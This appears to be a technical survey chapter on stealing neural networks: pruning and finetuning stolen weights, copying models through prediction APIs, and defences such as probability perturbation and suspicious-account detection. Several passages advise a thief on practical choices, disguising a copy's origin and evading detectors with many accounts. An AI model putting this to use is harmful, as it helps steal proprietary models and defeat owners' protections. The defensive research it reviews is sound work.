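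Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or layers. A channel in a convolutional network is the output of one filter, and a simple method ranks filters by the sum of their absolute weights. To remove a neuron, the thief deletes its row of weights and its bias, then deletes the column that multiplied its output in the next layer. Halving the width of every layer leaves a weight matrix between two hidden layers with half its rows and half its columns, or a quarter of its entries. The pruned copy has a different architecture and runs faster without special hardware. But it loses more accuracy than it would if the thief removed the same share of weights individually, because a weak neuron can still have some important weights.

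### How researchers restored accuracy, and what a thief can use

Liu and colleagues found that the weights left after structured pruning gave no advantage over random initial weights, although people who prune networks had long assumed the surviving weights were valuable. They compared pruned and finetuned networks with networks of the same reduced size trained from scratch. A slimmed ResNet-34 reached 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet after pruning and finetuning, 72.8% when trained from scratch for as many passes over the data as the original, and 73.0% with extra passes. With 80% of its channels removed, PreResNet-56 reached 74.7% on CIFAR-10 after finetuning and at least 88.3% when trained from scratch.

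On ImageNet, however, finetuning after unstructured pruning gave higher accuracy than training from scratch. A ResNet-50 finetuned after losing 60% of its convolutional weights scored 76.1%, almost the same as the original, while the best network trained from scratch with the same pattern of zeros scored 74.9%. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that newer methods, which adapt the weights and the mask together, also beat training from scratch.

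Stolen weights can still be useful to a thief even though inherited weights add little after structured pruning, because the networks trained from scratch had the full training set, which the thief lacks. Liu and colleagues accept that pruning can be much faster when a trained model already exists and there is little budget for training, as is the case for the thief. Their results do suggest that the thief should avoid removing most of a network's channels. Longer finetuning doesn't help much either, since extending it from 40 to 160 passes over CIFAR-10 changed accuracy by no more than about 0.1 points.

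*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) tests three ways to retrain the weights left after pruning. Standard finetuning starts from their final values and uses the low learning rate from the end of training. Weight rewinding resets them to their values at an earlier point in training and repeats training from there. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final values but repeats the higher learning rates from the later part of training. Both kinds of rewinding beat finetuning when retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original training time.

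For their best results, Renda and colleagues removed 20% of the remaining weights, retrained with learning-rate rewinding for the full original time, and repeated. Eight rounds leave $0.8^8$, or about 17%, of the weights, and ResNet-50 still matched its original accuracy at that size. On ImageNet, each round takes 90 passes over the data, so eight rounds require eight times as much training as the original network did.

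Little of this helps a thief with a small dataset. Weight rewinding needs a saved version from earlier in training, which a file of final parameters does not contain. Learning-rate rewinding needs only the training schedule, which the owner may have published or the thief may guess. But Chen and colleagues saw a large loss of accuracy when they quadrupled the learning rate for finetuning, which suggests that high rates are risky on little data. Long retraining on the full data would also undo much of the saving that motivated the theft. The thief's most practical choice is moderate unstructured pruning followed by finetuning at a low learning rate.

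### The pruned copies of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues tested this attack at pruning rates of 20% and 60%. The last row of the table repeats the accuracy of copies they finetuned in all layers without pruning.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset | SpeechCommands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model | 98.5% | 84.8% | 74.4% | 94.9% |
| 20% pruned, then finetuned | 98.7 ± 0.1% | 81.7 ± 0.2% | 69.7 ± 1.1% | 95.4 ± 0.2% |
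| 60% pruned, then finetuned | 98.6 ± 0.1% | 81.1 ± 0.6% | 68.8 ± 1.0% | 95.0 ± 0.5% |
| All layers finetuned, no pruning | 98.7 ± 0.1% | 79.9 ± 1.4% | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 95.8 ± 0.3% |

The digit and speech copies lost no accuracy. With 60% of their weights removed, the CIFAR-10 copies lost 3.7 percentage points and the ImageNet copies lost 5.6. But raising the share of weights removed from 20% to 60% lowered accuracy by less than one point on every dataset.

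Most of the damage therefore seems to come from finetuning on little data rather than from the missing weights. On CIFAR-10 the pruned copies did slightly better than the unpruned ones, perhaps because a network with fewer adjustable weights overfits less. Pruning more clearly reduced accuracy on the ImageNet subset, where the 60% copies were 2 points below the unpruned ones.

The copied networks change more internally than in accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured the average absolute difference between a neuron's output in the victim model and in the copy, using inputs designed to drive the victim's neurons to extreme values. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 0.15 for copies with all layers finetuned, 0.28 after 20% pruning and 0.62 after 60% pruning. On the ImageNet subset, the figures were 0.02, 0.11 and 0.77. In further tests on CIFAR-10, the differences grew much faster with the pruning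 rate than with the amount of finetuning data, and the team concluded that pruning greatly distorts internal activations.

That conclusion is less certain for the other two networks. On MNIST, re-initialising the last layer and retraining changed the neurons' outputs by 0.31, nearly three times as much as 60% pruning did. On the speech data, 20% pruning changed them barely more than finetuning alone did.

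There is still good reason to expect pruning to distort the inner neurons' values. Finetuning shifts most weights slightly, while pruning sets many to zero at once, and each layer passes the resulting errors to the next. Finetuning after pruning rewards only correct labels, so it can restore the network's answers without returning the inner neurons to their old values. But the distortion is limited. An independently trained CIFAR-10 network differed from the victim by about 3.1, five times as much as the copy with 60% of its weights pruned.

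### Ranking the weights of a language model

Magnitude pruning can fail badly on large language models because it ignores the inputs that the weights multiply. In the five-weight neuron, the smallest weight, 0.02, had the largest input, 10, so it contributed 0.2 to the output. If the thief removes only the weight with the smallest magnitude, the output drops from 0.7 to 0.5. Removing the −0.05 weight instead would raise the output to 0.8, an error half as large.

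Language models have a few features with far larger values than the rest of their layer. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, explain that a weight can be tiny and still be crucial if it carries one of these outliers. A method called Wanda therefore scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over a small sample of text, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the single input in the example, the scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, so Wanda removes the second weight first. SparseGPT, another widely used method, also takes into account how the inputs vary together, and adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones.

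Structured methods score larger units, such as channels or layers. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps the channels with the largest activations on sample text. Another tries removing each run of consecutive layers and chooses the run whose removal raises the model's error least.

The ranking takes very little data or time. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Wanda and SparseGPT each needed 128 text samples of 8,192 tokens, or about a million tokens. Wagner and colleagues used more samples and still pruned a model of about 8 billion parameters with Wanda in three minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

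### How much quality is lost, and how much returns

Researchers measure the damage partly by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Wagner and colleagues pruned nine models to a 2:4 pattern, which keeps two of every four consecutive weights. They then repaired each model one block of layers at a time, training the remaining weights until the block's output matched that of the original block. As in the five-weight example, the target comes from the unpruned network, so the thief needs only ordinary text and the stolen file, not labelled data. The results below are for two sizes of Qwen2.5, repaired with 256 text samples. Accuracy is averaged over seven sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

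| Model and ranking | Perplexity after pruning | Perplexity after repair | Accuracy after pruning | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, magnitude | 5,974.8 | 10.2 | 41.2% | 61.5% |
| 7 billion, Wanda | 16.0 | 9.6 | 59.2% | 61.5% |
| 7 billion, SparseGPT | 13.0 | 9.7 | 60.8% | 61.6% |
| 72 billion, magnitude | 226.3 | 5.9 | 51.1% | 69.0% |
| 72 billion, Wanda | 6.0 | 5.9 | 69.3% | 69.9% |
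| 72 billion, SparseGPT | 6.8 | 6.4 | 69.2% | 69.4% |

Magnitude pruning nearly destroyed the smaller model's ability to predict text, but brief finetuning made it as accurate as the models pruned with other rankings. The choice of ranking matters much less after finetuning, although it still changed accuracy by several points for some of the smallest models in the experiment.

A longer repair still takes little compute. Wagner and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-3-8B in no fixed pattern, which raised perplexity from 5.83 to 9.14. Repairing the model for 1.4 hours on one GPU, with 2,048 samples (at most 8.4 million tokens), lowered it to 7.68. Finetuning with a form of LoRA that preserves the zeros reached 7.70 but took 19 hours and 64 times as many samples. Neither method recovered all the lost quality. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*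 (2025) reports a smaller remaining gap for the older LLaMA-7B, which scored 60.0% on reasoning questions before losing half its weights and 58.8% after pruning and repair.

Networks are harder to repair after structured pruning, especially at high compression rates. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) studies models that take both images and text. When these models were compressed by up to about 45%, finetuning on 5% of the training data recovered more than 90% of the performance that finetuning on all of it could restore. At 60% compression, the small dataset recovered a smaller share, and the model had to relearn abilities rather than just readjust.

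Extreme pruning leaves a model that barely works. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes cutting Qwen3-32B to 3.4 billion parameters in a single step, with all 64 layers kept but made much narrower. The pruned model's perplexity was 15,300 before retraining.

Average scores on multiple-choice questions can also overstate how well a pruned model works. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed seven layers, a quarter of the total, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After finetuning, the model kept only 47% of its original performance on tasks that required it to write out an answer. Finetuning all parameters raised this to 48%, and so did using ten times as much data. A thief who wants to sell a chatbot or a coding assistant would notice this loss, even if the copy still answered most multiple-choice questions correctly.

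### The cost of a smaller language model

For a structurally pruned model that works well, developers usually rely on distillation, in which the original model serves as a teacher. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies this method to a Polish language model, gives the loss as

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_v/\tau)\,\big\|\,\sigma(z_c/\tau)\big)$$

Here $z_v$ and $z_c$ are the raw scores of the original and the pruned copy for the next token, and $\sigma$ is softmax. A higher temperature $\tau$ evens out the probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's, and is zero when they match. According to the paper, restoring accuracy takes less than 3% of the data used for the original model's main training.

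For a model trained on trillions of tokens, even 3% is tens of billions. *UniComp* (2026) estimates the computing time needed to make Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, which NVIDIA pruned from Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA used 94 billion tokens for distillation, after using another 100 billion to adapt the teacher to the new training text. On about 256 GPUs, this would take 2.3 to 7.5 days, or roughly 14,000 to 46,000 GPU-hours. Few casual thieves could pay for that, but a rival company could.

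Whether pruning and retraining is worthwhile depends on how it compares with training a small model from scratch. Xu and colleagues compared the two. They trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half its parameters and retrained the rest on 50 billion more. They also trained models of the same reduced design from random parameters, some on the same 50 billion tokens and others on all 250 billion. The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of questions.

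| What they removed | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then retrained on 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Channels (narrower layers) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Single weights, by Wanda | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

Developers who have to train the large model themselves should compare the pruned model with the last column, since they pay for all 250 billion tokens. By that comparison, removing layers or channels this way is no better than training a small model for longer. The thief pays only for the last 50 billion tokens, because the victim has already paid for the rest, so the right comparison for the thief is the first column. The stolen weights add between 3.7 and 6.5 points there.

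The advantage over training from scratch shrinks as the thief removes more of the network. When Xu and colleagues kept only 2 of the network's 32 layers, removing about 81% of its parameters, the pruned model performed about as well as one trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens. The experiment covers only one model family, and the pruned models were retrained on plain text without distillation, though distillation might have helped them.

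### A cheaper model and a disguised one

Pruning a copied network can reduce the resources needed to run it and make it harder to recognise. The best pruning method for one of these purposes is often poor for the other.

Only some kinds of pruning lower running costs. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Google's TPU processors, a network with half its layers trained 1.9 times as fast as the original and a narrower one 1.4 times as fast, while unstructured pruning and the 2:4 pattern brought no speedup. Recent NVIDIA GPUs, however, have circuits that exploit the 2:4 pattern when the model is in use. Legitimate developers also prune models to save money. Mistral made models of 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters by repeatedly pruning and distilling a larger one, Mistral Small 3.1, at what *Ministral 3* (2026) calls a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. A thief could build a similar range of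 products from a stolen model and undercut the owner's prices.

Magnitude pruning disguises a copied network less than the pruning rate suggests, because it keeps the largest weights. If the weights in a table follow a bell curve centred on zero, the smallest 60% account for only about 13% of the sum of squares. The cosine similarity between the original table and the pruned one is then $\sqrt{0.87}$, or about 0.93, where 1 means they point in the same direction and unrelated tables score near 0. Gentle finetuning would not change this similarity much. The zeros may even attract attention, since ordinary training rarely leaves more than half of a network's weights at exactly zero.

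Structured pruning makes the copy's origin harder to detect by comparing weights. The copy has fewer parameters and its weight matrices have different shapes, so the owner must first work out which of the original neurons remain. But structured pruning also reduces accuracy more. Distillation restores it by training the copy to reproduce the victim model's output probabilities. The better this works, the more closely the copy's answers match the original's.

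## Copying a network through its prediction API: query, label, train

Distillation needs only the original network's outputs, so it also works for a thief who has no access to the victim's parameters. The thief sends the auxiliary samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to the victim model's prediction API, the interface customers' programs use to query the service, and records the probabilities it returns. The thief then trains a new network on this transfer set until its probabilities are close to the recorded ones.

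Researchers have worked mostly on how to choose the inputs, and the rest of the loop is much the same in every attack. Training needs no further queries. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, simulate a thief who sends each of 50,000 photographs once and then makes 50 training passes over the recorded answers. The owner's logs would record the 50,000 queries but not the training.

### The loss and its gradient

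Let $p$ be the victim's probability vector for an input and $q$ the copy's. The thief minimises the cross-entropy between them, averaged over the transfer set:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_i(x_n)\,\log q_i(x_n)$$

The copy computes $q$ from its raw scores $s$ with softmax, so $\log q_i = s_i - \log\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Because the victim's probabilities sum to one, the loss on a single input simplifies to

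$$L = \log\sum_j e^{s_j} - \sum_i p_i s_i, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = q_i - p_i$$

This is the same rule as in finetuning, probability minus target, except that the target is the victim's probability instead of 1 or 0. The gradient is zero when the copy's probability vector matches the victim's.

Developers who distil their own models use essentially the same loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they use to repair pruned models, differs from the cross-entropy only by a quantity that depends only on the model being copied, so both give the same gradients. But the owner of a distilled model consents to the copying and can therefore supply more information. Oliynyk and colleagues' 2023 survey describes distillation in which the student learns to match the teacher's output at every layer. A legitimate developer usually has the true labels as well,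 whereas the thief simulated by Ullah and Khojasteh has only unlabelled photographs and the victim's final probabilities.

### What a probability vector adds to a label

Suppose the victim returns (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) for cat, dog and fox, and the half-trained copy gives (0.60, 0.15, 0.25). The copy picks the same label as the victim but makes fox too likely and dog too unlikely. If the victim returned only the label, the thief would have to use (1, 0, 0) as the target.

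| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's probabilities | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Copy's probabilities | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Gradient from the full vector | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gradient from the label alone | −0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Training moves each score against its gradient. Training on the full vector raises the dog score, as it should, while training on the label lowers it. If we apply one step with a learning rate of 1 directly to the scores, the copy's probabilities become about (0.64, 0.16, 0.20) with the full vector and (0.73, 0.11, 0.16) with the label. The label has already pushed the cat probability past the victim's 0.70, and further steps on this photograph would push it towards 1.

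The thief can make up for some of what the labels leave out by sending more queries.

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers. Every paper that compared probabilities with labels found that probabilities gave better copies. Ullah and Khojasteh found almost no difference. Their CIFAR-100 copies reached 47.3% accuracy with full probability vectors and 47.0% with labels, and their CIFAR-10 copies reached 81.4% and 81.6%. Both gaps are within the variation between training runs.

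This is because well-trained classifiers are overconfident. For a typical photograph, the CIFAR-10 victim assigned its top class a probability above 0.99999, so the probability vector was nearly the same as the label alone. The CIFAR-100 victim typically assigned a total of 0.6% to the other 99 classes.

Those small numbers can still be useful. In distillation, developers often raise each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescale the results to sum to one. At $T = 2$, the vector (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) becomes (0.54, 0.32, 0.14), which gives the lesser classes more weight in training. When Ullah and Khojasteh had the service soften its CIFAR-100 answers with $T = 4$, the copy's score rose by 4.7 points. A thief who receives unrounded probabilities can soften them without the service's help, so the 0.3-point gap probably understates the value of the full vector.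 On CIFAR-10, however, the same softening lowered the copy's score by a point. Softening helps only where the victim's lesser probabilities contain useful information about how the classes resemble one another.

### Architecture and a pretrained start

The thief must also choose which network to train. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained copies on labels alone, using up to 45,000 of CIFAR-10's own training pictures as queries. One of their victims was SimpleNet, a network of about 5 million parameters with 91.8% accuracy. They copied it into a randomly initialized SimpleNet and into two ResNets pretrained on ImageNet. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then fidelity.

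| Copy | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, random start | 50.3% / 50.4% | 78.8% / 79.9% | 90.3% / 90.6% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 82.2% / 81.3% | 92.1% / 90.0% | 95.3% / 91.7% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 81.7% / 80.0% | 92.6% / 89.7% | 96.3% / 92.0% |

With 1,000 labels, a pretrained copy with the wrong architecture was 32 points more accurate than a copy with the right architecture trained from scratch. With 10,000 labels, it was more accurate than the victim. The extra accuracy came from pretraining on ImageNet, which the thief can use for free. The two copies differed in both architecture and starting point, so the comparison cannot separate those effects, but it shows that a thief can do well without knowing the victim's architecture.

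Earlier work treated the architecture as more important. The Knockoff Nets attack queries the victim with public pictures unrelated to its task. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) found that this attack worked less well when the copy's architecture differed from the victim's. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that it still performed well with a different architecture if both networks were pretrained. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites evidence that knowing the architecture raises fidelity.

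Oliynyk and colleagues recommend choosing the architecture to suit the thief's own data. The smaller ResNet-18 often did better with few queries, and ResNet-34 did best with all 45,000, even against SimpleNet.

A pretrained victim can be harder to copy when the thief starts from random parameters. With computer-generated pictures as queries, a SimpleNet copy reached 68% fidelity to either victim trained from scratch, but only 51% to a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. One of the victims trained from scratch was also a ResNet-34, so architecture does not explain the gap between the two ResNet-34s.

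### Aiming for accuracy or for fidelity

The most accurate copy in the table, at 96.3%, labels 8% of the test pictures differently from its victim. This matters only to an attacker who needs fidelity, for instance to prepare a further attack.

Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity relative to a chosen set of inputs, and the right set depends on what the attacker plans to do with the copy. An attacker looking for altered pictures that fool the victim needs the copy's predictions to match the victim's on altered pictures. To find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, the attacker needs the predictions to match on unaltered inputs, including unusual ones, and also needs the copy's confidence to track the victim's.

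They also show theoretically that for networks with random parameters, a broad class of learning methods, including gradient descent, can reach high fidelity only with a number of samples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. Trained networks are not random, so this worst-case result does not predict what happens with a real service.

The experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better* show that a copy can disagree with its victim mainly on inputs the victim gets wrong. One victim, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, had 93.6% accuracy. A copy with the same architecture reproduced 98.4% of its correct answers but only 21.1% of its mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the victim's accuracy limits the copy's fidelity, though the limit is not strict. A copy can exceed it by reproducing enough of the victim's errors, as the ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet did, with a fidelity of 91.95%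 against a victim accuracy of 91.76%.

The choice of queries may explain part of this. A network makes few mistakes on the pictures it learned from, so a transfer set built from those pictures contains few mistakes to copy. Calculations from the published scores show that when the queries came from CINIC-10, a related collection, the ResNet-18 copy of SimpleNet reproduced about 43% of the victim's mistakes, up from 23%. But that copy was also less accurate, and weaker networks tend to share more errors on hard pictures anyway.

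In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) ask whether even a high-fidelity copy can replace the original. They extracted one copy per task, then made thousands of variants of it by randomly switching off 1% to 10% of its units. On a chest X-ray task, fidelity stayed near 96%. Yet for 30% to 72% of the X-rays, depending on how many units they switched off, at least one of 5,000 variants gave a different answer from the unaltered copy.

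That measure, called ambiguity, can be high even when each variant differs on very few inputs. If each of 5,000 variants differed on a random 0.1% of the X-rays, ambiguity would exceed 99%. A thief uses only one copy, so the worst single variant is more informative. It differed on less than 4.4% of the X-rays.

On tasks that predict income and employment from census data, variants with similar fidelity differed in how they treated white and Black people, so a buyer of the copy could not assume that a fairness audit of the original still applied. But the study did not train many copies independently, so it does not show how much two separate thefts of the same model would differ.

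### Rounding and withholding the answers

The owner can limit what a thief learns by returning only some of the model's output probabilities. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, report that OpenAI's API returned the top 2% of the available probabilities and AI21 Studio, another language-model service, the top 0.03%. Hiding one of three probabilities doesn't help, because the thief can find it by subtracting the other two from 1. But if the service shows only two of 100, the thief knows just the sum of the other 98 and has to guess how that sum is divided among them.

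Rounding the API's probabilities does little to prevent copying unless the rounding is severe. *ES Attack* (2020), whose attack uses synthetic queries, found that rounding to two decimals had practically no effect on the copies, while rounding to one decimal weakened the attack. With no decimals, most copies in the digit and handwriting tests still exceeded 80% accuracy. Rounding to whole numbers turns (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) into (1, 0, 0), which is equivalent to a label, and (0.48, 0.48, 0.04) into (0, 0, 0), which doesn't identify a class.

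The precision of the API's confidence scores matters more when the attacker solves equations for a simple model's parameters instead of training a copy. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that rounding the scores to two or three decimals weakened such an attack, but the attack still did far better than one that used only labels.

Withholding confidence scores hurts honest users. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that acts on a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold. If the API returns only a label, the vehicle has no score to compare with that threshold. A thief can still train on the labels, preferably starting from a pretrained model, and the 82% accuracy from 1,000 labels shows how well that can work.

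### Steering the copy with altered probabilities

An owner can also return a full but misleading vector. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) describes an early version, a final layer called Reverse Sigmoid that distorts the probabilities while largely preserving the label. Different original vectors can produce the same distorted one, so the thief cannot simply reverse the calculation. Mazeika and colleagues found that the layer barely affected the service's accuracy but changed the probabilities so much that they were of little use to customers.

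Their own method, gradient redirection, starts from the thief's training step. For one query, the update to the copy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i p_i\,\nabla_\theta \log q_i$$

Each term is the change that would make class $i$ more likely, weighted by the served probability $p_i$. Whoever sets those probabilities therefore partly controls the direction of the update.

The owner chooses a direction $z$ in which to push the copy's parameters and a limit $\epsilon$ on the total change to the vector. Each class's value is how far its term points along $z$. The algorithm then moves up to $\epsilon/2$ of probability from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest. Mazeika and colleagues prove that no other change within the limit pushes the copy further along $z$.

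Suppose the model's probabilities for cat, dog and fox are (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), $\epsilon = 0.5$, and cat has the lowest value. If fox has the highest value, the service returns (0.45, 0.25, 0.30), and the label is still "cat". If dog has the highest, the service returns (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), and an honest user gets the wrong label, "dog".

The owner doesn't have the thief's copy, so the full defence, GRAD², computes the values on a stand-in network trained on the thief's queries. GRAD² uses the same $z$ for every query so the pushes add up instead of cancelling. The table shows the accuracy of copies when the thief's queries resembled the victim's training data.

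| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model | 94.0% | 75.0% | 81.4% |
| Copy, no defence | 91.0% | 64.5% | 59.7% |
| Copy, service gives up 1 point of accuracy | 83.6% | 56.6% | 45.9% |
| Copy, service gives up 5 points | 76.6% | 47.0% | 39.3% |
| Copy, probabilities change by 0.1 in total | 90.5% | 63.5% | 58.2% |

Giving up one point of accuracy takes 7 to 14 points from the thief, but it also gives customers of the CIFAR-10 service about one sixth more errors, since the service was wrong on 6% of pictures without the defence. Someone who relies on the probabilities might accept the degradation in the last row, but the defence hardly works at that level.

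The tests also favour the owner, because the stand-in network learns from all the thief's queries before the service answers any. Khaled and colleagues object that a real service may lack the hardware for such training, and that the extra calculations delay every answer. They propose a formula that alters the probabilities without a stand-in network, and report that this produces answers 37 times as fast.

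The thief can respond by discarding the altered probabilities and keeping only the top label. Mazeika and colleagues found that this usually gave a worse copy than training on the altered probabilities, though it worked better when the defence was very aggressive.

### Altering everything except the label

ADS-C, the defence that Ullah and Khojasteh published in July 2026, guarantees that the label never changes. It adapts a method for language models. The owner keeps a small stand-in network and estimates, for each query and class, whether making a copy believe more strongly in that class would make the copy worse overall. A positive estimate $\Delta_i$ marks a harmful class. The service then returns

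$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + \lambda\,\Delta\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. If $\lambda$ is the same for all inputs, a harmful class often overtakes the right one, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ more than a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels changed. ADS-C therefore lowers $\lambda$ for each input until the top class stays ahead. With $t$ for the top class, the largest strength it allows is

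$$\lambda(x) = \min_{i\,:\,\Delta_i > \Delta_t} \frac{\log(p_t/p_i) - 0.05}{\Delta_i - \Delta_t}$$

or the strength the owner asked for, if that is smaller. When the top class leads by less than the reserve of 0.05, the service returns the vector unaltered.

Suppose the estimates for (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) are (0, 1, 4). The strength limit is 0.98 for dog and 0.65 for fox, so the service uses 0.65 and returns (0.38, 0.26, 0.36). Cat is still first, but fox has risen from 5% to 36%. A copy trained on this vector learns that the photograph is almost as likely to show a fox as a cat.

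| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model, with or without the defence | 92.7% | 71.2% | 80.1% |
| Copy trained on ordinary probabilities | 81.4% | 47.3% | 47.8% |
| Copy trained on defended probabilities | 51.8% | 30.0% | 34.5% |
| Copy trained on labels only | 81.6% | 47.0% | not reported |

Without the per-input limit, the service would have to lose 22 to 33 points of its own accuracy to do the same damage. Repeating a query and averaging the outputs does not help the thief, because the same input always gets the same altered vector.

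But the bottom row shows a serious limitation: a thief who knows about the defence can ignore the probabilities and get a copy as good as before. Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge this and describe the defence as removing the incentive to use probabilities. In their main experiments, probabilities gave the thief almost no advantage over labels, so the defence took away very little. It takes away more when softened probabilities would have helped. The defence doesn't affect honest users who read only the label, but it gives deliberately wrong probabilities to anyone who needs them to judge risk.

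To hurt a thief who uses only the labels, the service has to give some wrong labels. When Ullah and Khojasteh dropped the limit for a random 10% of inputs, the CIFAR-100 service lost 6.4 points of accuracy and the label-only copy fell from 47.0% to 38.5%. The copy lost only about 1.3 points for each point the service lost.

### Giving wrong answers only to suspicious accounts

Defenses harm honest users less if the service can tell them apart from thieves. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examine each account's latest 16 or 32 queries. Their detector compares the network's internal features for those queries with its features for the training pictures, class by class. If the two differ too much, the account gets random answers.

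When a thief queried the service with unrelated public pictures, the defense cut the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy from 87.1% to 12.4%, not far above guessing. It cut the copy's accuracy from 89.0% to 10.2% in a label-only attack with synthetic queries, so a thief could not evade the defense here by ignoring the probabilities. The service's own accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points on any of the five tasks.

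Those figures were measured on test pictures similar to the training data. The detector could mistake an honest customer with unusual pictures for a thief, and the customer would then receive random answers, which are worse than slightly altered probabilities. Mei and colleagues built in a correction for differences from the training data, and in tests with pictures from other collections, the detector still separated most honest queries from the thief's.

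A thief can try to avoid detection by mixing in suitable pictures or by spreading queries over many accounts. Mixing failed in the tests. With 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 pictures among the queries, the copy reached 27.5%, while a copy trained on those 5,000 alone, with undefended answers, reached 70.5%. Mei and colleagues concede that using many accounts could defeat the detector, but they expect the thief to need thousands. A well-funded thief might manage that, since Anthropic's accusation involved 24,000 accounts.

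The detector also depends on the thief's pictures resembling the training data less than the customers' pictures do. Atli and colleagues had already pointed out that this kind of detection fails when the thief has pictures from the same source as the victim. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by replacing the served model with several distilled models, trained together to answer ordinary queries well and to be hard to copy.

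A thief who has enough suitable pictures still has a reason to steal a model, because the pictures need labels. Naming 200 species correctly in a set of bird photographs, which anyone could take, requires an expert, and the thief can get the names from the victim model instead. Mei and colleagues overlook this when they argue that such a thief has no need to steal because they could train a comparable model some other way.

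## Choosing the queries from public data

A thief who wants to copy a bird classifier but has no photographs of birds can send it photographs of other things. A classifier divides its probability among its classes for any input, so the network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and foxes also returns three probabilities for a teapot. Those probabilities are useless to an honest customer, but the victim model computes them with the same parameters it uses for cats.

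A simple classifier shows how much such an answer can reveal. Suppose the victim measures two features of a picture, $u$ and $v$, and its cat score exceeds its dog score by $au + bv$. The thief can measure the features too but doesn't know $a$ or $b$. Because the probabilities come from a softmax, the gap between the scores equals $\ln(p_{\text{cat}}/p_{\text{dog}})$, which the thief can calculate from the probability vector. A picture of a teapot with $u = 1$ and $v = 0$ produces a gap of 2, so $a = 2$. A picture of a rug with $u = 0.5$ and $v = 1$ produces a gap of 0, so $b = -1$. From these two pictures, neither of which shows a cat or a dog, the thief has learned that the decision boundary between cats and dogs is the line $v = 2u$.

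Deep networks have far more features and combine them non-linearly, so the thief needs many queries and gets only an approximation. The queries still have to vary in the features that the victim uses, since a second teapot with the same $u$ and $v$ would have revealed nothing new. The copy also still has to compute features similar to the victim's, which is much easier if both networks started from the same public pretrained model.

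### Copycat CNN

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) tried this on deep image classifiers. Their idea came from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network mislabel them. These images show that a network will assign its classes to inputs unlike anything in its training data, so the team guessed that a copy might be able to learn the classes from unrelated inputs.

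Their victim models recognised everyday objects, pedestrian crossings in satellite images, and seven facial expressions. For the queries, they gathered about 3.3 million pictures from ImageNet and 123,000 from COCO, another public collection. They discarded the original labels and kept only the label that the victim gave each picture. They then finetuned a pretrained VGG-16 network, the same architecture as the victim's, on the newly labelled pictures.

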